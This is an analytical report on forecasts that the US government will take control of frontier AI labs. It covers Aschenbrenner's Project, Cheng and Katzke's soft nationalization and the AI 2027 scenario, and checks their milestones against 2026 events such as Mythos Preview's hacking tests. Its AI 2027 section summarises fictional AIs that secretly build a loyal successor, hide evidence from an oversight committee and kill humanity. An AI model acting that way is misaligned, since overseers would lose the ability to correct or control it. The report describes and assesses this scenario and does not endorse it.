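Aschenbrenner adds that the frightening demonstration could be "something else entirely", so almost any alarming event could be called the trigger after the fact, and several events in 2026 could qualify. His dates are easier to test. He predicts that around 2026 or 2027 the mood in Washington will become somber, and people in the Pentagon and Congress will ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. He expects the Project to be under way by late 2026, 2027 or 2028, and superintelligence to exist by 2030.

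### What The Project would look like

Aschenbrenner thinks the project will most likely take the form of defense contracts, or a joint venture between the government, the AI labs and the big cloud companies, rather than a military seizure of the labs. The labs would merge their efforts "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). He compares the merger to the safety commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023, which were also voluntary in name. Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and would act as a check on the project. He suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials, because Congress and even the vice president knew nothing of the original Manhattan Project.

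The core team would be a few hundred researchers, who would move to a secure site, be closely watched, and have less freedom to quit. The United States would pool its resources with close allies, as Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed to do for the atomic bomb at Quebec. Other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

Aschenbrenner expects military uses to stay with the government and private companies to develop civilian ones once the most dangerous period is over. His example is Boeing, which built the B-47 and B-52 bombers with the military and then used the technology for the 707 airliner. Boeing can sell civilian jets to anyone, but stealth fighters only to the government.

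Aschenbrenner's comparison with Boeing makes The Project sound milder than it would be. The Pentagon is Boeing's customer and decides who else may buy its weapons, but it does not merge Boeing with its competitors or keep Boeing's engineers under constant watch. A merged lab working in a secure facility under a government chain of command would be much closer to an agency acting as director. Companies would still have a larger role than they do in the nuclear weapons program. Aschenbrenner points out that companies help make parts of nuclear weapons but may never possess an assembled one, whereas in The Project they would help build and run the whole system.

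### Why he thinks officials will insist on control

Aschenbrenner gives four main reasons why the government has to lead. He predicts that officials will share this reasoning once they believe superintelligence is near.

Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks security alone is enough to require a government project. A private company, he argues, probably cannot protect its model weights if stealing them becomes the top priority of China's Ministry of State Security. It would need help from American intelligence agencies, strict controls on its staff and eventually physical protection for its data centers.

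He also worries about who would command superintelligence. If it is the most powerful weapon in the world, the head of the company that built it would have something like a private nuclear arsenal, and might even be able to overthrow the government. The labs' special governance arrangements do not reassure him, because he says they collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He presumably means OpenAI's nonprofit board, which dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and had to take him back within days. The courts, the Constitution and the habits of the military have restrained the use of force for much longer.

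Safety is another reason Aschenbrenner gives for a government project. Competing startups have commercial reasons to rush, and he thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow in a year when the situation changed every week. Someone might have to decide whether to delay a training run for three months over an ambiguous safety test, on the same day that intelligence agencies reported that China had stolen the weights. He compares these to wartime decisions and is not sure the government would make them well.

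The last reason Situational Awareness gives is that only a government can defend the country against new weapons, negotiate with rivals or stop other states from building superintelligence.

Officials could accept all of this without creating The Project. They could address the security problem by requiring vetted staff and guarded data centers at companies that remained separate, and the worry about chief executives by passing a law on who may authorize military use. Aschenbrenner's prediction that they will choose a single merged effort depends on their believing that time is very short and that anything less than a merger would lose the race. He is confident that a government project of some kind will come, and the open questions he names include when it starts, which allies join and whether it is competent. But his prediction of a merger is more specific than the prediction that Washington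 will get involved, and less certain.

### How the milestones have fared

| Milestone | Aschenbrenner's date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats PhDs at raw problem-solving | 2025 or 2026 | On time |
| Nvidia's yearly revenue passes $200 billion | 2025 | About right |
| AI revenue reaches $100 billion a year | By mid-2026 | Slightly late for the industry, later for any single AI developer |
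| Automated engineers with blind spots | 2026 or 2027 | On time |
| Somber mood in Washington | 2026 or 2027 | Partly visible |
| AI can do an AI researcher's whole job | 2027 | Not yet |
| The Project is under way | Late 2026 to 2028 | No public sign |
| Superintelligence | By 2030 | Not yet due |

The capability forecasts have held up best. In 2024 the hardest widely used test was GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions on which the best model scored about 60 percent and experts in the field scored about 80. Aschenbrenner expected models to master it within a generation or two. The finance blogger Philipp Dubach (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, counted this among the predictions that had come true by May 2026. AI has improved even faster in mathematics. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 97.6 percent of the hardest tier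 of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems. The best score on an earlier version of that tier was about 5 percent in July 2025.

Research is further from full automation, roughly as Aschenbrenner predicted for this date. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted, and in September that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, under human supervision. Both figures are the company's own, and it used its own models to estimate the second. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Strong engineering with poor judgment fits what Aschenbrenner called an automated engineer with blind spots. However, nobody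 outside the companies has confirmed that AI research is going 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

Revenue is the milestone he most clearly missed at first. *How did Leopold do* (2026), a check of his predictions done mostly by an AI model, found in March that the best run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $60 billion, against the $100 billion he had predicted for mid-year. A reader replied that being off by less than a factor of two was not bad, and the gap has since narrowed. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's run rate above $65 billion at the end of July, and Axios reported from unnamed sources in late September that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. If these reports are right, the two companies together passed $100 billion during the summer, though neither had done so alone.

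His forecast for Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, looks better. In 2024 many analysts expected revenue of $120 billion to $130 billion in 2025, while he expected more than $200 billion. Fortune reported in August 2026 that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year to $96.2 billion. That implies about $47 billion in the same quarter of 2025, an annual rate of nearly $190 billion, and revenue was still rising.

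Data centers and power plants are also going up, though the largest cluster Aschenbrenner forecast is still far off. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach lists ten gas-fired plants that Meta ordered for a planned 7.5-gigawatt site in Louisiana, and more than 250 gigawatts of new gas capacity in development in the United States. But the trillion-dollar cluster that Aschenbrenner expects The Project to build would need 100 gigawatts, and the research group Epoch AI put the largest operating AI data center at about 0.95 gigawatts in September 2026. Meeting his date would require a hundredfold increase in about four years.

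Aschenbrenner also argued that the United States should not build its AGI data centers in the Gulf, comparing this to running the Manhattan Project in the United Arab Emirates. By May 2026 the Stargate UAE data center was under construction, with an eventual capacity of 5 gigawatts. If the US government already thought of frontier data centers as weapons plants, it would probably have objected more strongly to one abroad.

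The political forecasts have been less accurate so far. Officials in Washington worry about AI more than they did in 2024, but the mood there is hardly the one Aschenbrenner described. According to the Associated Press, Trump vowed in September 2026 never to "stifle" AI, while leading executives urged caution. The labs have not merged, and there is no public sign that their core researchers have moved to a secure site. The forecast runs through the end of 2028, so it could still come true.

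Dubach found the same split in the wider record, counting eight predictions about technology and infrastructure as confirmed by May 2026 and eight about political economy as falsified. He argues that Aschenbrenner tells one vivid story with dates instead of giving probabilities, and that this works for subjects that follow a steady trend, such as computing power, but works badly for elections and executive turnover. The tally is weak evidence by itself, because it comes from one blogger and depends heavily on which claims he counted. His explanation is plausible, though, and it would apply to The Project, which depends on what presidents, Congress and company boards decide.

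### Kannegieter's doubts about AGI by 2027

Trent Kannegieter (2024) made the most detailed early criticism of the timeline in *AI Timelines and National Security*, an article for the legal website Lawfare. He argued that Aschenbrenner's forecast relied on four unproven assumptions: that GPT-4 was as smart as a bright high-school student, that models could reason, that a shortage of training data would not hold them back, and that researchers would solve hallucinations, the false but convincing statements that models produce.

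Later results have weakened Kannegieter's argument about reasoning. He cited GPT-4's failure to multiply long numbers and its successors' scores on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles meant to test whether a system can handle new problems. In July 2024 the best model scored 43 percent on ARC, while people averaged 84. Two years later the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified a score of 97.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. By then the foundation had released a much harder version, and the best models scored below 1 percent on it in March 2026. In September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent on that version under the foundation's standard conditions, though people can solve all of it.

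His worry about data was reasonable, and Aschenbrenner shared it. If training larger models on more internet text had been the only way forward, progress might well have stalled. Instead, companies got large gains by letting models use more computation to think about each problem. Aschenbrenner had proposed this as a kind of unhobbling, and Dubach lists it among Aschenbrenner's successes.

Kannegieter's point about reliability has held up better. Kannegieter warned that a research agent that even occasionally makes things up and then builds on them would soon be useless. When OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" in September 2026, more than half of the intern's successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human help, according to Help Net Security. This problem could make 2027 too early. OpenAI's target for a fully automated AI researcher is March 2028, which would make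 Aschenbrenner's forecast wrong by only a few months. But a company's target is not independent evidence, and Kannegieter could still be right that the last steps take much longer.

The takeover forecast could still come true if AGI comes later than 2027, because officials could start a government project in the mistaken belief that superintelligence was near. Kannegieter feared this. He compared the mood that *Situational Awareness* might create with the domino theory, the belief that if one country fell to communism its neighbors would follow, which helped draw the United States into Vietnam. He wrote that leaders who believe a contest for survival will be over in three years can justify almost anything, including nationalizing the labs and keeping foreign researchers out of them.

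### Does the forecast help to bring itself about?

Other critics make the broader charge that Aschenbrenner's forecast is performative, meaning that it helps create the race it predicts. They draw on the theory of "securitization" in international relations, which holds that a problem becomes a security matter when someone with authority presents it as a threat to survival and the audience accepts that. The public then tolerates measures it would normally reject. Flu kills thousands of Americans in an ordinary winter without closing the schools, but Covid closed them within weeks. Covid was also more dangerous, so the facts matter, but they don't alone determine how a country will react.

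Critics argue that *Situational Awareness* teaches officials to see AI as a weapon in a contest with China, so they hide research, build faster and distrust negotiation. In their account, China then does the same, which seems to prove that the race was real all along. The critics think this makes an agreement to slow down or build AGI jointly, which might have been possible, much harder to reach. Aschenbrenner dismisses treaties as unstable because either side could gain a decisive advantage by racing ahead. But if a lead could disarm a nuclear power, each side would also have a strong reason to make sure that neither gets such a lead.

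Aschenbrenner replies that he is mainly describing what governments do when a technology becomes this important, not asking for The Project. He says most of his friends in San Francisco find the idea obvious once they consider it.

A forecast can help bring about what it predicts, as when a rumor that a bank will fail causes a run on it, so calling the essay a forecast does not answer its critics. Aschenbrenner also plainly wants people in Washington to act on what he says. He writes that the United States "must win" and that an earlier government project would be better than a later one, and he ends the chapter on The Project by imagining some of his readers at work there, in a secure facility in the desert.

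Aschenbrenner also has a financial stake in AI. His fund managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025, when Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, described his influence as reaching from Silicon Valley to Washington. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) described the fund as multibillion-dollar. His stake gives him a reason to encourage enthusiasm for AI, but it isn't clear that he would profit from a government takeover. A government that spent trillions on chips and power would enrich the companies that supply them, but it could also limit what those companies earned or whom they could sell to.

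The essay could push events toward its own prediction, as critics charge, but it is unclear how much it has done so. In November 2024, five months after it appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. The essay may have influenced that recommendation, but the commission's job is to assess risks from China, and it might have reached the same idea alone. Much of what alarms officials comes from the models themselves. When Amazon's cloud division reportedly warned them about an Anthropic model in June 2026, they had reason to worry whether or not they had read Aschenbrenner. He is more likely to influence how they respond. An official who sees AI mainly as a race with China may ask the NSA to deal with such a warning, while one who sees a faulty product may leave it to the Commerce Department.

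## Soft nationalization and AI 2027: forecasts of control by degrees

The Project would have a starting date, but other forecasters expect the government to gain control in steps, none of which would look like a takeover at the time. In August 2024, two months after *Situational Awareness* came out, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke published *Soft nationalization* in response. *AI 2027*, published the following April by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a fictional account of the next few years, much of it month by month, in which the White House and the Pentagon play large parts.

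### Why Cheng and Katzke doubt there will be a second Manhattan Project

When the Army took over atomic research, the field had hardly any private industry. Cheng and Katzke point out that frontier AI in 2024 had more than $1 trillion in private funding, tens of thousands of people working on it and effects throughout the economy. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and Nvidia about $3 trillion, so the government could hardly buy them. Cheng and Katzke expect that taking only their AI labs would still set off a huge legal and political fight, because the companies had built their long-term plans around AI.

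Cheng and Katzke also think officials would not want a merger. American policymakers have generally favored private competition since the 1980s, and merging the labs into a single government one would end the rivalry and variety that arguably put the country ahead. Officials would probably not need a merger, because they could address nearly all their security concerns by combining milder measures. Cheng and Katzke treat full nationalization as a last resort.

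The argument about size is strong against a government purchase of Google but weaker against Aschenbrenner's forecast of defense contracts or a joint venture, which doesn't require the state to own anything. The remaining disagreement is whether the labs will merge. Officials who value competition will resist a merger as long as they think they have years. They may care much less about competition if they come to believe that China could have superintelligence in twelve months, and Aschenbrenner predicts that they will believe something like this.

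### The levers

Cheng and Katzke use "soft nationalization" to mean control that grows through one policy measure after another. They list thirteen groups of measures, which they call levers, and order most groups from mild to severe. The last column of the table places each group on the scale from customer to owner.

| Group of levers | A mild lever | A severe lever | Degree of control |
|---|---|---|---|
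| Oversight | Live data on the company's operations | Officials stationed permanently inside it | Tester |
| Management | Official advisers | Executives chosen by the government | Mostly director |
| Joint projects | One-off contracts | Labs merged into a federal agency | Customer to owner |
| Development | Reports on large training runs | Ban on training above a set size | Tester to director |
| Customers and uses (two groups) | Lists of major customers, reports of misuse | Government as sole distributor | Tester to gatekeeper |
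| Computing power | Reports on chips and cloud use | State-owned data centers | Tester to owner |
| Personnel | Security clearances | Researchers employed or even conscripted by the state | Director |
| Research secrecy | Classification of some research | Government ownership of the results | Gatekeeper to owner |
| Cybersecurity | Reports of break-ins | Compulsory defenses and government audits | Tester to director |
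| Containment | Isolated test environments | A federal off-switch for running models | Gatekeeper to director |
| Shareholding | Minority stake | Full purchase | None to owner |
| Profit and tax | Special taxes | Capped returns for investors | None |

Most groups of measures span several degrees of control, so a measure's name gives little idea of how much power the government gains from it. "Joint projects" could mean anything from a single contract for translation software to the end of the company. Shareholding varies too. Unlike an ordinary small stake, a "golden share", which carries a veto, would let the state block major decisions at very little cost.

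The levers also aren't specific to any one agency. Cheng and Katzke give national security as the motive throughout, but many of their precedents are civilian, such as the inspectors whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants, the licensing of new drugs, and the government's 2008 rescue of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Their forecast could come true even if the Commerce Department held all the new powers. They therefore predict that state control will grow for security reasons, but only sometimes that security agencies will exercise it.

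One reader objected that contracts and some kinds of oversight shouldn't be called "soft nationalization", since most industries are heavily regulated without being even partly nationalized. Cheng and Katzke agreed that the term fits many of the individual levers badly. The Cairo Review similarly says the word "nationalization" "can obscure as much as it clarifies". The wording matters because if every contract and every test counts as a step toward soft nationalization, the forecast can hardly be wrong. Cheng and Katzke also give no dates or probabilities, and they warn against relying too heavily on any one scenario. Their firmest prediction is that officials will try milder measures before they try ownership. It would be false only if a government seized a lab without trying much else first.

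### Control without ownership

In their reply about owning and controlling AI in the discussion under *Soft nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke also name what they think Washington cares about: cybersecurity, weapons development and keeping the technology from China. The government could largely control these areas while owning little or nothing of the companies and having less say over commercial products. For example, a company might need permission to let anyone use its model to search for software flaws, but be free to sell the same model as a math tutor. Once the government has that arrangement, it isn't obvious what it would gain by buying the company.

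The same model can tutor students and hack computers, which makes it hard to control one use without the other. Companies can separate the two to some extent by training the public version to refuse dangerous requests or by giving the full version only to chosen customers. But if officials don't trust these safeguards, they have to restrict the whole model, as seems to have happened with the two Anthropic models that went offline in June 2026. A government that wants control only over dangerous uses may therefore end up controlling ordinary ones too, at least for a while.

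### An arms race in 2029

Cheng and Katzke illustrate their model with three invented scenarios, for low, medium and high control, and stress that they don't claim any of them is likely. The medium-control scenario involves the military most.

In late 2029, American intelligence agencies see signs in satellite images and intercepted messages that China is developing drone swarms that could fight together without human direction and might get through American and Taiwanese air defenses. The news leaks, and the public is alarmed. The United States has fallen behind because China tied its AI labs closely to its arms industry, while Washington mostly paid for exploratory research and left the labs alone.

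The government then does several things at once:

- It starts a large development partnership with the AI companies and requires them to devote substantial resources to military work.
- It requires security clearances for key researchers and for engineers on defense projects.
- It restricts the sharing of important research with people in countries that are not allies.
- It puts its own representatives on the companies' boards, to see that the work speeds up defense projects and stays secure.
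- It requires permits to own or use the most advanced chips, because the older export controls have failed to stop smuggling.

Once these measures are in place, the companies are still private and competing, but the state decides part of what they build, who may work on it and who sits on the board. Its role is between a customer's and an owner's, like that of a director, and the Pentagon would presumably have much of that power. Each measure on the list is close to something the government already does with defense contractors. A lawmaker could support each one separately without ever voting for a takeover, which is why Cheng and Katzke's idea is easiest to see here.

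The low scenario is set in 2027, when China and Saudi Arabia use enormous salaries to hire away hundreds of top researchers. The government places officials in the labs to identify key researchers and limits where they may work and travel. In the high scenario, set in 2035, a biotech startup's AI makes it easy to design viruses that target particular ethnic groups. The government buys the company, moves its staff into a federal agency and bans similar research elsewhere, but it does not nationalize the rest of the AI industry.

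### The government's part in AI 2027

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain uses each of its AI systems, from Agent-1 to Agent-5, to speed up the research that produces the next. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they threw out several drafts and started over.

In AI 2027, China is the first country to begin nationalizing AI research. In mid-2026 its leader, who has long distrusted software companies, commits to catching up and starts by making AI companies share what they know. Over the next year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent, and China builds a guarded development zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with offices and housing for them. More than 80 percent of China's new AI chips go there. American companies still have far more computing power,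 so Chinese intelligence plans to steal OpenBrain's model weights.

In AI 2027, the American government starts as OpenBrain's customer. In late 2026 the Defense Department hires the company for hacking, data analysis and research, though the department's purchasing rules slow the work down. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which it keeps to itself. About fifty officials know what Agent-2 can do. Fifteen are from the White House, ten each from the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and five from the AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. Only a fifth are from the Defense Department, so the first officials to know are mostly civilian.

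In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the government in February, and the Pentagon sees that thousands of copies working in parallel would be a great advantage in cyberwarfare. Somebody raises the possibility of nationalizing OpenBrain, and a staff member drafts a memo with options from doing nothing to full nationalization. The president's advisers from the tech industry warn him against killing "the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he adds some security requirements to OpenBrain's defense contract.

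China then steals the weights of Agent-2. Its agents use an insider's credentials to copy them from 25 servers at once, about 4 percent from each, and finish in under two hours. One of OpenBrain's monitoring programs detects the transfer too late to stop it. The White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage.

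By May the defense contract requires a security clearance for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models. Some foreigners lose their positions, as do people with suspect political views and people who worry about AI safety, because officials fear that they might talk to the press. One spy remains until August, when the government wiretaps OpenBrain's employees and catches him. The government also draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act to take data centers from OpenBrain's American competitors and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise the company's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent. The Pentagon prepares plans to bomb Chinese data centers.

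In October, a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* an internal memo with evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals other than those its makers intended. Congress issues subpoenas. The White House fears both the AI and OpenBrain, which it thinks is getting too powerful. It expands the defense contract to create an Oversight Committee of executives and officials who run the company jointly. It also considers replacing the chief executive, but gives up after the staff protest.

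Nearly all of this happens through one contract. Congress passes no law to authorize the committee, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say in a note that they expect Congress and the courts to be too slow, too divided or too deferential to stop the company. That is plausible for a single year of very fast change. The scenario also depends on OpenBrain agreeing to each new clause, which it does because it wants the president's protection from regulation and from its rivals. Events would go differently if the company refused, as Anthropic refused some of the Pentagon's terms in early 2026.

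### Who holds power in the two endings

AI 2027 splits into two endings when the Oversight Committee decides whether to keep using Agent-4. The committee votes 6 to 4 to continue in one ending and 6 to 4 to slow down in the other.

If the committee continues, it keeps formal authority but loses control. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4. Agent-5 knows what evidence would make the committee stop it and makes sure none appears. By mid-2028 it still asks for permission on important decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its advice. The armed forces reluctantly let it run weapons without human direction. In 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. The security agencies have more AI than ever in this ending, but eventually no human institution holds any power.

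If the committee slows down, researchers shut Agent-4 off and build a safer system. The president then persuades OpenBrain's competitors to accept what the text calls "soft nationalization". He uses the Defense Production Act to close the advanced AI projects of five companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. In return for not suing, the five companies' leaders get places in the merged project. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that without this cooperation the plan would be "a huge political and legal nightmare".

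In AI 2027, a new committee of five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president, commands the most powerful technology in the world. During the 2028 election, the opposition candidate demands that Congress control the AI instead, and the vice president replies that Congress would be too slow. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't think this arrangement can last, and they consider two outcomes plausible. Some members might tell Congress what is going on, and power might then spread back to elected institutions, or some might use the AI to end democracy. They also describe how a president could take control alone, by claiming command of military AI as commander in chief and then ordering it to make later systems loyal to him.

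The first ending is closer to a forecast than the second. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it by asking what seemed most likely, then wrote the second by asking what would most likely lead to people staying in control. The big merger under the Defense Production Act happens only in the second ending. In the first, which they found more plausible, a plan to seize rivals' data centers is never carried out, and the government's formal role goes no further than a joint committee at one company. They don't recommend either ending.

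### How the scenario has fared

In February 2026, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, checked its first year in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that progress on the measurable predictions was running at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Different ways of combining the categories give 58 to 66 percent. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75 percent, but they consider that a worse guide. At 65 percent, the jump from automated programming to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, which would push it later unless AI speeds up the research.

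These figures measure AI progress and don't test the scenario's political forecasts. Its chapters on 2025 are about agents, data centers and training, and the government does almost nothing in them except hear from OpenBrain that its model is safe. If the 65 percent figure is right and officials respond to AI at the same points in its development as they do in the story, the theft moves from February 2027 to about the beginning of 2028, and the Oversight Committee from October 2027 to early 2029. By then the United States will have a new president, whose advisers may think differently about taking over AI companies.

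Kokotajlo and colleagues consider their forecast much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, because the earlier part extends existing trends and the later part depends on AI speeding up its own development. They chose a particular legal form for the Pentagon's contract only to be concrete, and were "not at all confident" that it was the most likely one. On the scenario's website, they say that the timeline is roughly the one they found most likely, and that their median date for AGI was somewhat later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview from August 2026, Lifland said they wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be at that level of detail, and that a specific hypothesis can be useful even if it is unlikely. It is therefore fairer to judge the scenario by whether the government gets involved in the way they describe than by details such as the size of a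 committee or the month of a theft.

Some of what AI 2027 forecast has happened early. OpenAI had contracts with the Defense Department by July 2026, while in the scenario the Pentagon signs its first direct contract with OpenBrain late that year. OpenBrain first shows the government an unreleased model because it wants to stay on good terms with the White House, and Trump's order of June 2026 created a voluntary channel for similar access.

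In AI 2027 the government never stops a release, so the scenario has no equivalent of the June 2026 action against Anthropic's models. In the scenario's July 2027, OpenBrain gives outside testers a cheaper version of Agent-3 a week before releasing it to the public. Early results suggest that it could help amateurs design a biological weapon if they got hold of the weights, but the government doesn't block the release. The real government acted as a gatekeeper earlier than this, and Cheng and Katzke's levers on customers and uses describe its action better than AI 2027 does.

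### How the two forecasts differ

| | Soft nationalization | AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Anything that worries security officials, such as foreign recruiting or a Chinese weapons breakthrough | Stolen model weights, then a leaked memo about a misaligned AI |
| Speed | Years, with examples set in 2027, 2029 and 2035 | About a year from first contract to joint committee |
| Instrument | A changing mix of rules, permits, contracts and shares | One expanding defense contract, and in one ending the Defense Production Act |
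| End state | Private companies under close control | A committee over one dominant company, which either loses control to the AI or holds nearly all power |

Most of the other differences come from speed. If officials have years, they can write a rule for each worry, Congress can hold hearings and companies can go to court, so a mix of separate controls is likely. If AI goes from automating programmers to surpassing every human researcher within a few months, only the president can act fast enough, and he will use whatever agreement is already in place. Which forecast is more plausible therefore depends partly on how fast AI progresses. The grading is some evidence for the slower version, though 65 percent of the very fast pace in AI 2027 is still fast.

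The number of leading companies also affects how easily the government can choose one to work with. Cheng and Katzke expect the government to keep several competitors, while AI 2027 has one company three to nine months ahead of the rest, making it the obvious partner for the White House. If different companies keep taking the lead, a president who took data centers from four companies and gave them to a fifth might pick the wrong one, and the other four would have a good reason to sue.

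Neither forecast puts a general or a spy chief in charge of frontier AI. In AI 2027, intelligence officers guard OpenBrain and tap its employees' phones, and the Pentagon pays for its work. But the committee answers to the president, and Kokotajlo and colleagues don't specify which agencies its government members come from. Early evidence for their version would probably appear in the terms of defense contracts. A clause requiring security clearances for everyone who works on a company's models, including those it sells to the public, would give a security agency a say over the whole company, which an ordinary purchase does not.

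## Which of the triggers named by forecasts have occurred

Aschenbrenner, Cheng and Katzke, and AI 2027 all predict that some event will frighten officials into treating AI companies differently. Several events of 2026 resemble the ones they described. How strongly these events support the forecasts depends on how closely they match the descriptions and which part of the government reacted.

### Four kinds of trigger

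A trigger is an event or capability that forecasters expect to bring in the security agencies. Forecasters name four kinds: a frightening demonstration of capability, the discovery of espionage, AI acting outside its developers' control, and a rival state's crash program.

Aschenbrenner's examples of a frightening demonstration are a model that helps novices make biological weapons and one that hacks critical systems. Cheng and Katzke's scenario for 2035 begins with AI that makes it easy to design viruses. The NSA should be the agency most interested in hacking, because it breaks into foreign networks and protects the government's own. A model that finds software flaws faster than people can would help with both jobs and would be dangerous in an enemy's hands. The Pentagon would have a weaker claim to lead after a biological scare, since public-health agencies have much of the expertise.

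*Situational Awareness* and AI 2027 both include espionage as a trigger. In the first, it is the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading labs, and in the second, it is the theft of a model's weights. Inside the United States, catching spies is mainly the job of the FBI, which is part of the Justice Department and is both a police force and an intelligence agency. The FBI usually responds by arresting someone, which gives the government no new power over the company that lost the secrets.

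In AI 2027, the government takes joint control of OpenBrain after a leaked memo shows that the company's AI may be pursuing its own goals. Aschenbrenner's example of a model that hacks critical systems is also a loss of control if nobody told the model to attack. Loss of control is a less obvious reason to involve security agencies, because a company with a faulty product normally faces regulators and lawsuits. The reason is stronger if the AI breaks into other people's networks, since the victims may not know at first whether a foreign state is behind the attack.

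All three forecasts include a rival's program. Aschenbrenner expects a large Chinese AGI effort, AI 2027 describes a guarded development zone beside a nuclear power plant, and Cheng and Katzke imagine Chinese drone swarms in 2029. Intelligence agencies would probably learn of such a program first and would brief the president on evidence that companies and civilian regulators could not check. Officials who feared losing a war would also have a direct reason to involve the military.

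### Claude Mythos Preview and the banks

The closest match to the capability trigger is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and kept from the general public. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model's hacking ability that month. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level exercises that no model could complete a year earlier.

The institute also built a simulated company network. Taking it over required 32 steps, from first scouting to full control, and the institute estimated that a person would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute therefore concluded that the model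 could probably attack small, badly defended networks, but it could not say whether the model could get into a well-defended one.

METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, estimated in May that an early version of Mythos Preview would succeed half of the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the model had roughly reached the limit of the test.

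The first high-level American reaction to become public came from economic officials. According to Mint, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell held emergency briefings for executives of the big Wall Street banks about the cybersecurity risks of Mythos Preview. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve are civilian bodies that protect the banking system as part of their ordinary work, and they treated the model as a danger to banks.

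Security agencies became more involved soon after Mythos Preview appeared. By early June the NSA was reportedly using Mythos against Chinese networks, and on 2 June an order from Trump gave the agency a role in testing new models. The order is the best candidate so far for a shift caused by a trigger, but companies could still decline the tests, and the timing alone does not show that Mythos Preview prompted the order.

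### The December statement on cryptography

The second capability event concerns the codes that protect bank transfers, private messages and military traffic. On 2 December 2026, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement about AI companies' discoveries, but they did not name the affected systems.

On the same day, the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer, if one were built, could break much of today's encryption. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin 2026), the NSA also told the operators to find and remove several older methods that it had never approved for those networks, though it did not claim that anyone had broken them. The agency warned that adversaries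 are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and upgrading the encryption will not protect messages that have already been copied.

A few days earlier, Anthropic had published an attack on structured lattices, the mathematical grids on which some post-quantum methods depend. Its researchers found the attack with the help of unreleased Claude models. The attack would need a quantum computer, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, and Anthropic said it had no practical consequences for today's systems. But the company also said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, at a time when the government is urging everyone to adopt methods built on them.

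The agencies may not have been referring to Anthropic's work. They spoke of discoveries by several companies, and the NSA left the lattice-based standards unchanged. Arab News reported in *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" and could not yet give all the details. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the most serious discovery is already public.

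The NSA led the response, so this event fits the forecasts better than the bank briefings do. But the agency was already responsible for the security of classified networks, and its instructions went to the networks' operators and suppliers, not to AI developers. An executive order that Trump signed in June had already set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest, and the companies' discoveries gave officials a reason to speed up that plan.

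The companies also cooperated without visible compulsion. They took their findings to the government, and eight of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, then publicly backed the NSA's advice. In 1978 the NSA tried to stop inventors from disclosing a cheap voice scrambler, whereas in 2026 Anthropic showed its lattice result to the government and to outside cryptographers and then published it.

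If companies get used to bringing every such discovery to the NSA and waiting for its answer, the agency could still come to decide in practice what they publish, even with no law requiring it. The voluntary review scheme of 1981 did not give the NSA this control because university cryptographers needed little from the agency. AI companies that want government contracts and good relations with the White House may find it harder to refuse.

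### A proven theft at Google

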